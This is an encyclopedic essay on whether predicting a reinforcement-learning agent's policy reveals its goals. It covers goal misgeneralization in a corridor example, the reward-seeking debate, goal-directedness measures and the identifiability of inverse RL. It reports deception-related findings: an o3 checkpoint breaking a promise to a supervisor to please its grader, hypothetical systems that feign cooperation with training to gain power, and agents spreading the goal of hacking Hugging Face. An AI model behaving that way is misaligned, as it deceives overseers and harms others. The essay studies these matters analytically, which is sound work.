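# Whether Predicting an Agent's Learned Policy Reveals Its Alignment with Intended Goals

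## Policies, world models and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The designers choose the reward with some purpose in mind and want to know whether the finished policy serves it. Predicting what an agent will do is not enough to know what it is trying to achieve, and even an agent with only two possible moves can show this.

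### A corridor with a coin

For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in square 3, and a coin lies in one of the other squares. At each step the agent moves one square left or right, or stays in place if a wall blocks the move. Each run through the task, called an episode, lasts four steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it first enters the coin's square and 0 at every other step. During training, the coin is always in square 5.

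Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which has only a few parts. A state *s* contains everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next (here, mainly the agent's square and the coin's square). An action *a* is a move. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and in the corridor every transition is certain. The reward function R gives a number to each state and action. The return adds up the rewards of an episode, with later ones counting for less:

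G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin in square 5 collects it on the second move, for a return of 0.9. An agent that reaches the coin on the fourth move gets about 0.73. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return.

An agent may also contain a world model, which predicts what follows from each action in each state. Model-based methods plan with such a model, whether learned or given. Model-free methods do not, and an agent trained with them may learn only rules such as "in square 3, move right", without making any predictions.

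After training, the agent walks right. Every move it has made fits both "reach the coin" and "go right", so watching more training episodes would give an observer no evidence for one description over the other. The two descriptions imply different moves only when the coin is to the agent's left.

| Coin in square | First move under "reach the coin" | First move under "go right" | Regret of "go right" |
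|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (training) | right | right | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | left | right | 1 |
| 1 | left | right | 0.9 |

The last column shows regret, which is the return an agent loses by following its own policy rather than the best one. Regret always depends on a reward function, here the coin reward. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching square 5 instead, the same walk to the right would have zero regret in every row.

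The corridor is a simplified version of a video-game experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In that experiment, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

### Reward, intended goal and learned goal

People use "goal" for three different things in this setting. The training reward is a function that the designers write down, or that a human or another program supplies. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve. The learned goal is what the trained agent actually pursues, so far as it pursues anything, though people disagree about how to define this precisely.

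The reward can fail to match the intention. If designers reward a cleaning robot for an empty camera image, it may cover its camera. This is specification gaming, and a better reward function would fix it. The corridor has a different problem, because its reward is correct. The agent is rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it lies, not for going right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an unintended goal can arise even from correct feedback, whenever several goals fit the training situations equally well. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the learning algorithm's built-in bias toward some solutions and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

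In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that runs to the right-hand wall when the coin moves fits this definition because it has kept its skill, while one that jitters in place does not. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent act in a goal-directed way while earning little reward. Shah and colleagues add that it must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excludes an agent that tries to reach the coin but cannot find the way.

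Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formally define the ambiguity in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a reward function such as "reach square 5" a proxy goal and one setting of the environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The corridor is non-distinguishing when the coin is in square 4 or 5, but distinguishing when it is in square 1 or 2. Only training on distinguishing levels can produce a preference for one goal over the other.

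A few distinguishing levels may not be enough, either. If the coin is in square 1 in one training episode out of a hundred, an agent that always goes right averages a return of 0.891, against a maximum of 0.9. Its expected regret is 0.009, and an imperfect training process could easily stop at this policy.

### Whether training on reward produces an agent that seeks reward

Another candidate for the learned goal is reward itself. Textbooks commonly describe the agent's objective as maximizing reward, and if that were right, we would already know the learned goal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed this view in an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

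The argument starts from what reward does mechanically. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, each action leads to an update of the network's weights θ:

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient term points in the direction that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The return G multiplies that change, so it determines how strongly training reinforces the action, but it need not be among the policy's inputs. In the corridor, the network receives the positions of the agent and the coin and outputs a move. Training strengthens whatever computation produced "right", and the update does not require that computation to involve the idea of reward.

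Turner illustrates this with a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen computations about trash. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it could press the button itself. But its decisions come from computations about trash, and pressing the button would not put any trash away. A robot that understood the situation might even avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot care less about trash.

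Turner argues that selecting for agents with high reward need not produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return if the agent explores widely enough to discover every large reward, but no sensible real agent explores that widely.

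This seems right as a refutation of "must". Whether reward-seeking is also unlikely is a separate claim, and there the replies have more force.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the essay that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor it over time. He argued that incomplete exploration would protect the task-focused policy only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes and Richard Ngo answered that an agent may adopt the task as its goal early, while the two still coincide, and that training may stop before anything changes that goal. The disagreement depends on how often reward and task completion diverge during training, and how much extra reward an agent can gain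 when they do. They never diverge in the corridor, but they probably do so all the time when a fallible grader scores a language model's answers.

A second reply is that some algorithms optimize reward by construction. One example is a program that generates many answers, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Turner concedes the point for AIXI, an idealized agent defined as a reward maximizer, and in 2023 he restricted the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

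The pseudonymous writer gwern argues that the thesis fails even with this restriction. In the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he gives the example of a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps pulling left forever. He contrasts this with a recurrent network, which has a memory, trained by the same method but given its reward history as input, with the levers switched from time to time. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes to the right one, even though its weights are frozen. It has learned a second procedure that tracks where the reward is and seeks it. So a training algorithm's lack of a model or plan for getting reward does not show that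 the networks it produces lack them too.

When should such a procedure win? *Physics of RL* (2026), a toy mathematical model, splits an agent's expected reward in one environment into two terms:

expected reward = p · (skill when reasoning about reward) + (1 − p) · (skill otherwise)

where *p* is the probability that the agent reasons about reward in a given attempt. If reasoning about reward gives an initial advantage and carries over between environments, while local habits do not, then *p* rises once the training environments are varied enough. The smaller *p* is at the start, the more variety this takes. The result leans heavily on those assumptions about transfer, which nobody has yet measured in a real training run.

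But there is now direct evidence that the tendency can grow. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader was described as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when it was described as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

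An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the view that reward-seeking is a remote possibility. It does not fully refute Turner, whose main claim was about what agents come to value for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader influence its behavior, even if it values the grader's approval only as a means to something else. Turner also noted in 2022 that he had not analyzed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Pretraining exposes such a model to text about graders and rewards before its first reinforcement update, so reinforcement can strengthen a concept of reward that the model already has.

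### Ways to predict a policy

Since the reward function does not settle what an agent has learned, researchers turn to the agent itself. Even with the whole policy in hand, they may be unable to say what it will do a minute from now, because its actions depend on states that have not happened yet. As Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set up the problem, the task is to estimate the probability of the next L actions given the present state and action:

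P(Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊L | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Whether a self-driving car turns left within the next minute depends on its policy and also on the traffic.

The easiest way to predict an agent's actions is to record many states and the actions that followed, then train a separate network to predict the actions from the states. This requires no access to the agent's internal workings, but the records don't guarantee that the predictions will be accurate in states unlike those recorded.

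An observer can go further by simulating the agent, running its policy inside a learned model of the environment. If the model were perfect, this would give the exact distribution of future actions. This is possible in the corridor, where anyone who has the policy can work out by hand what the agent does when the coin is in square 1. For a car that drives by camera, the simulator would have to produce realistic images of streets, and errors in those images can make the simulated car's path diverge from the real one's.

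A third approach is to read the agent's inner state, the intermediate computations it makes before acting. Some agents plan explicitly by running candidate moves through a world model, and an observer can inspect those simulated moves. In most networks, the inner state is a long list of numbers, called activations, that takes special tools to interpret. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations, such as the coin's square. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the agent uses it, since a network that always goes right may still encode where the coin is. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers can perform an activation edit, which means changing the activations while the network runs and seeing whether the behavior changes. If they overwrite "coin in square 5" with "coin in square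 1" and the agent turns left, the agent was using the coin's position to choose its moves.

### What there is to predict

Researchers can use these methods to ask what the agent will do in familiar situations, what it will do in new ones, and what it is trying to achieve. Success on one of these questions does not imply success on the others.

An observer can perfectly predict what the corridor agent does in training, because it always goes right. But no amount of further training data would show what it does when the coin is in square 1. An observer can find that out by simulating the agent or by moving the coin there.

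Suppose the observer does this and the agent turns left. That rules out "go right", but "reach the coin", "reach the round yellow thing", "earn reward" and "do whatever the person keeping score would approve of" all predict the left turn. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that rival theories about what advanced AI systems will want each propose a motivation that produces behavior training rewards highly. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three such systems. One wants reward or something close to it, one wants long-term power and cooperates with training to get it, and one has a collection of narrow habits that happen to score well. In the idealized case where a single way of behaving scores best, all three behave identically in training, but they can behave very differently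 once deployed.

A complete policy fixes the agent's action in every possible state, so there is arguably no need to talk about goals when every state can be listed and checked, as in the corridor. But nobody can list all the states that a language model or a car might meet, let alone check them, and knowing the agent's goal helps predict what it will do in the unchecked ones.

An agent's world model does not reveal its goal either. Two corridor agents could both correctly represent that the coin is in square 1 and that two moves left would reach it, yet one walks left and the other walks right. A probe that read both networks perfectly would find the same predictions in each, because the agents differ only in which predicted outcome they act to bring about.

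## What it means for an agent to have a goal

It is natural to say that two agents have different goals if they share a world model but act differently. Philosophers disagree, however, about what it means to have a goal. Some hold that an agent has a goal if assuming so is a good way to predict its behavior. Others hold that a goal is a state inside the agent that causes the behavior.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that AI agents can have goals of their own, while calculators and compilers only carry out their operators' goals. It cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

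### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. The player could take the physical stance and trace the electrical signals through the machine, or take the design stance and work out from the program what it will do if nothing breaks. Both methods are far too laborious against a good program. It works better to take the intentional stance, which means asking which move would be most rational given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has about the board. Dennett remarks that a player who refuses to take this stance will lose.

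People take the same stance toward animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, nearly everyone can predict where it will go without knowing anything about its brain. They assume the mouse believes what it can see, wants to eat and stay alive, and will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

In 1971 Dennett left open whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires, since ascribing them yields the same predictions either way. He went further in *True Believers* (1981), holding that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in great volume is a believer in the fullest sense. Its beliefs are objective facts, but an observer can detect them only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it works. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses this view against critics who call the agency of AI systems a useful fiction about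 mechanical devices. It argues that if ascribing agency to a system is that useful, this is good evidence that the agency is real.

One worry is that the strategy works on too many things. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "wants" to find the best way to ground. Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A goal belongs in an explanation when it unifies behaviors that no single mechanism unifies. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. A corridor agent whose network amounts to the rule "move right" fails for the same reason.

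### Goals as causes inside the agent

On the opposing view, as Dennett describes it, having a belief is like having a virus. It is an internal matter that outsiders can often guess correctly but that only an examination can settle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) connects this view to the belief-desire-intention tradition in the philosophy of action, which holds that a person's reason for acting is an inner state that causes the act.

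Psychologists can test for such a state using only an animal's behavior. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers infer that it represented the water as a goal and combined this with its knowledge of the maze. If it keeps going there, it has only a habit. Moving the coin in the corridor is the same kind of experiment, because it also uses behavior alone to draw a conclusion about something inside the agent.

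*Instrumentalism 2*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, summarizes an example of Dennett's on which the two views disagree. Mary is a person, Ruth has a copy of Mary's design, and Sally produces the same behavior from a different design. For Dennett, all three are the same intentional system. Someone who thinks of goals as causes would want to look inside Sally before deciding whether she has any. If she were an enormous table listing an action for every situation, nothing in her would play the part of a desire.

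### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They start from a candidate utility function, which gives a number to each outcome much as a reward function does. They then ask how well an agent's decisions fit the hypothesis that it is trying to make that number high. Since a clumsy mouse can still want cheese, the hypothesis has to cover every level of competence. For a single decision, it predicts action *d* in state *s* with probability

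π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. E[U | d, s] is the expected utility after the action, and β stands for competence. At β = 0 the predicted agent acts at random, and at high β it nearly always takes the best action. Of all the policies that reach a given average utility, these are the most random, so the hypothesis assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well it does.

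The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the margin by which the best of these predictions beats blind guessing among *n* actions:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Setting β to log 2 reproduces this behavior exactly. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between the two moves gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

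The same calculation applies to the corridor agent that always goes right, if we count only its first move and utility depends only on whether that move is toward the coin or, under the rival hypothesis, to the right.

| How often the coin is on the left | MEG for "reach the coin" | MEG for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| never (training) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| half the time | 0 | 0.69 |

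In training, both hypotheses get the maximum score, and their scores differ only slightly if the coin is occasionally on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit. MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behavior in the situations the agent meets, so a spurious goal can score as well as the true one until those situations change.

Because β may be negative, an agent can also score high by avoiding a goal, so a mouse that always runs from the cheese gets 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues also computed optimal policies for a small grid world with a cliff. As they widened the rewarded region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. They also had a neural network search for the best-fitting utility function, and that function's score stayed between 32 and 36. The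 agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so "reach those squares" predicted its path better than the reward it was maximizing. The goal that best predicts an agent can therefore be narrower than the intended one even when the agent does exactly what its designers rewarded.

They also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. For example, an agent that aims at something next week will look at least as strongly directed toward whatever it must bring about tomorrow. So an agent can score high for the intended task even if it does the task only as a step toward something else.

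### Separating willingness from ability

MEG gives a low score to a mouse that badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

R_π is the agent's return, R_random is the return from acting at random, and R_best is the return from the best policy available to an agent with the same capabilities. The score is 1 if the agent makes full use of its capabilities, even if it solves the task imperfectly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated what the agent can do.

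In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a language model must stack the two tallest blocks from a small set. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement is noisy. To assess the model's capability, they separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If random stacking gave 15 cm on average, the simulated agent 17 cm and the actual model 16 cm, the model's score would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

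Most of the models, all from spring 2025 or earlier and since superseded, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained it to be brief and finish on time. A low score could therefore mean weak pursuit of the stated goal or strong pursuit of another one. A high score is just as ambiguous, because a model whose only goal was approval would also have reason to build a good tower.

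An agent can also head in the wrong direction because it is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's moves against the agent's internal picture of the maze as well as the real maze.

### Classifying agents from the inside

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimization at all, whatever the goal. They generate some policies at random, and others by inventing reward functions and finding a near-optimal policy for each. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

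G(π) = P(π | optimizing an invented reward) / P(π | choosing at random)

Nobody can compute this ratio directly in a large environment, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives probability *p* that a policy came from optimization, then G = *p* / (1 − *p*). For example, *p* = 0.8 gives G = 4. In another version, they compare ordinary invented rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero in nearly every state and so should favor policies that look far ahead.

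For language models, they had to work by analogy. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-2 on math problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. They then trained a classifier on the activations to tell these kinds of training apart. It could do so on models fine-tuned with a different set of math problems, with an accuracy above 70% for those corrected on every token.

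The classifier recognizes how a model was trained, and the step from sparse training to goal-directedness is an assumption. To check the approach on a simpler system, Xu and Rivera took policies trained on a taxi-driving game and scrambled 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that no ground truth exists to check such a classifier against, and even a perfect classifier would not reveal which goal an agent has.

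### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of these methods measures an objective property. Their first example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No strategy is better than any other for getting cheese, so every strategy is optimal, and aimless wandering is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. By the same reasoning, every agent would be goal-directed toward everything it cannot affect.

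MEG does not have this defect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever an agent's decisions cannot influence the utility. All policies then reach the same expected utility, and the most random of them is blind guessing, so the score compares blind guessing with itself. Rajcic and Søgaard know of the proof and reply that zero is also the maximum in this maze, so all behaviors are equally directed toward the cheese. The scores are equal, but a zero means no measured goal-directedness. The same reasoning covers their variant in which the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. The real problem is that MEG also gives zero to a hungry mouse that searches the empty maze passage by passage, though that mouse is surely looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept such cases because they treat MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence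 need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

The objection about grain is harder to answer. A finite record of behavior fits many descriptions of a goal, and each description can be refined without end. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. But most of these descriptions predict different behavior in some situation, so an experimenter can test them by replacing the cheddar with cream cheese or feeding the mouse first. The objection does show that an agent's goal is always relative to a list of alternatives that somebody thought to compare.

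Another argument against behavioral measures is that their results depend on the choice of formal model. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, because any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing the actions it performs. Rajcic and Søgaard add the example of two mice seeking one piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the modeler's interpretation depends on whether they assume the mice are cooperating or competing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the observer chooses even the boundary between agent and environment.

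They also doubt that looking inside would help, because different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the weights determine everything a network does. Anyone could sort the two groups by running the networks on a few examples, so the weights did contain the information that the probe failed to extract.

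Even if every measure of goals depends on a model, such a measure can still predict behavior. Dennett's *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which some philosophers consider obviously real and others obviously useful fictions, while engineers use them to work out whether a truck will tip over. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, by stating which candidate objectives it compares. Once researchers have fixed the candidates, variables and situations, they can no longer choose the score. Everitt and colleagues found that their models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only the researchers' framing. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided that users state the assumptions. That would meet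 most of an engineer's needs. Designers need to know whether the intended goal predicts an agent's behavior better than the dangerous alternatives do, and rarely need to know its goal under every conceivable description.

### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho clear up part of this dispute by separating a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists separate syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, the form is the reward function, and its meaning is a preference ordering over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Different reward functions can express the same ordering. Doubling every reward in the corridor, for example, doesn't change which policies are better. Similarly, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend roughly the same conduct, though the second is an easier starting point for a plan.

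Some preferences cannot be captured by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the agent's current state and action. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and its designers only want the turns to match. The acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. Together, these two policies include each possible turn in each room once, and so do the two mixed policies. If the reward depends only on the current room and turn, both pairs therefore have the same total return, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn higher returns than the mixed ones. Abel and Ho report a general theorem to this effect. A researcher who searches only among such rewards for an agent's goal could therefore miss it.

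Dennett's account is about what a goal means, while the causal view is also about the form the goal takes inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard's point that different networks can realize the same goal is therefore no threat to Dennett, who expects it, but it is a practical difficulty for anyone trying to find goals by inspecting a network.

### How much a predicted policy would reveal

On Dennett's view, an observer who could predict an agent's actions in every possible situation would nearly know its goal. The observer would still have to find a goal that fits the predictions, and several might fit equally well, because the same policy can be optimal for many reward functions. But if two goals implied the same action in every situation, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which one the agent really has. Predictions within the training distribution reveal far less about the goal,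 as the tie in the corridor shows.

On the causal view, even a complete prediction of an agent's behavior is only evidence about its goal. It would usually be strong evidence, since it is hard to see how an agent could turn toward the coin wherever it lies without some internal state that tracks the coin and guides the agent's movement. But Sally's table would behave the same way without such a state.

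The two camps can often agree on what to do. Nobody can check every situation, so even a follower of Dennett has reason to look inside an agent for clues about how it will behave in the unchecked ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such methods might hold up better than their own when situations change. The disagreement matters in practice when training continues. Training changes a network's weights, so two networks with identical policies today can have different policies after the next round. A developer who plans further training therefore has a reason to care how a network produces its behavior, even after predicting all of it.

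## Proofs about inferring a goal from a fully known policy

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy can learn nothing more by watching it. In the corridor, this observer would have a list of the agent's moves for every combination of square, coin position and number of steps left. Nobody has such a list for a large network, but several researchers have assumed one and asked whether an observer could infer the agent's reward function from it. They call this task inverse reinforcement learning. It is usually impossible with the policy alone, but becomes possible under strong assumptions about the agent.

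### Many reward functions fit one policy

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an exact test of whether a policy is the best one for a given reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows. A policy π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the agent's expected return from each state if it follows its policy. So the inequality means that the policy's move leads, on average, to at least as good a state as any other move would.

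Inequalities like these usually have a whole region of solutions. If an agent walks to the coin wherever it is placed, a reward for reaching the coin satisfies them. So does any constant reward, such as 0 at every step. It makes all policies equally good, so no observation of any agent can rule it out.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes no difference either. Adding 1 to the reward of every step is also harmless in the corridor, since every episode lasts four steps and every policy gains the same 3.44. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that this depends on controlling episode length. If the episode ended at the coin, the extra 1 per step would reward the agent for delaying. Going straight to a coin in square 5 would earn 2.8, while wandering first and taking it on the fourth move would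 earn 4.17.

A less obvious change is to add a shaping term, which depends on a function Φ that gives a number to each state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. For example, let Φ be 1 in square 4 and 0 in every other square and after the episode ends. Entering square 4 now adds 0.9 to the reward, and leaving it on the next move subtracts 1. Discounting multiplies the second amount by 0.9, so the two cancel. An agent that walks to a coin in square 5 gets 0.9 for entering square 4 and then 1 − 1 = 0 for taking the coin, so its return is still 0.9. The new reward function ranks all policies exactly as the coin reward does, even though anyone who read it would think the agent cared about square 4.

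Two reward functions can also differ without that difference showing in the agent's behavior. A reward of a million for jumping from square 3 to square 1 in one move has no effect, because the agent cannot jump. A small reward for something the agent can do may also leave its behavior unchanged. Suppose the agent also earned 0.1 for first entering square 2 while the coin was in square 5. Going left first would delay the coin until the fourth move, for a return of 0.1 + 0.73 = 0.83, so the agent would still go right and collect 0.9. The bonus would have to exceed 0.17 for the agent to go left first.

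Agents that act with some randomness would reveal that small bonus by going left slightly more often, but their behavior would still not reveal the shaping term. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such an agent's behavior determines its reward only up to a function like Φ. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can also vary arbitrarily in situations that have probability zero, such as the jump.

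### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh regard rescaling rewards as superficial, like switching from dollars to cents. They think an experimenter can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by putting the agent in a different environment. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may get a reward only at *x*, or also a small one at a square *y* along the way. The experimenter can find out by adding walls that put *x* at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, then seeing where the agent goes.

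An experimenter who can freely rewire the environment needs few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other, and the agent's choice shows which one rewards it more. One experiment can test many pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates, so finding the best of *d* states takes about log₂ *d* experiments, and finding the worst takes as many again. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent stops accepting the gamble when α passes 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from worst to best. Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate.

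They call this degree of control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective at identifying the rewards.

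The proof also assumes that the agent's reward depends only on its state and that the agent acts optimally in every environment it enters. The second assumption fits trained networks poorly. If an experimenter rewired the corridor so that the "right" action moved the agent left, an agent that habitually chose "right" would keep doing so, and the procedure would incorrectly infer that it preferred the left-hand end. Retraining the agent in the new corridor would restore its competence but might also change its goal.

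### Agents that choose with some randomness

A perfectly optimal agent shows which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a more informative kind of agent, which earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of randomness. Such an agent takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

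π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Q(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes *a* in state s and acts well afterwards, and V(s) is what it can expect from s overall. If λ = 1 and the agent goes right 73% of the time, going right must be better by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

This still doesn't determine the reward. With the coin in a fixed place, the corridor has five squares and two moves, so there are ten rewards to find. The policy supplies only five independent numbers, the probability of going right in each square. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function *v* whatsoever, the reward

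f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

produces the same policy, and that *v* is then the agent's value function V. An action can be attractive because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good, and one policy cannot separate the two.

An observer who knows the policies of two agents with the same reward function can often determine that reward up to a constant, provided the agents have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments. For example, the shaped reward for square 4 is equivalent to the coin reward at a discount factor of 0.9, but an observer could tell them apart at 0.5. An agent with the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.5 gives half weight to the penalty for leaving square 4, so a visit there earns it 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With the coin in square 1, it would do best to step into square 4 first and then walk back to the coin,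 for a return of 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525. Going straight to the coin would earn 0.5, which is what an agent rewarded only for the coin would do.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the condition that is easy to check. It applies when the two agents differ only in their discount factors and have two actions. The reward is identifiable, up to a constant, if the only way to number the states so that both actions from any state lead to equal numbers is to give every state the same number. Suppose the coin stays in one place and the walk goes on forever. In square 1, moving left leaves the agent where it is and moving right takes it to square 2, so squares 1 and 2 must have the same number. In the same way, square 2 requires squares 1 and 3 to match, square 3 requires 2 and 4 to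 match, and square 4 requires 3 and 5 to match. All five numbers are therefore equal, and the reward is identifiable.

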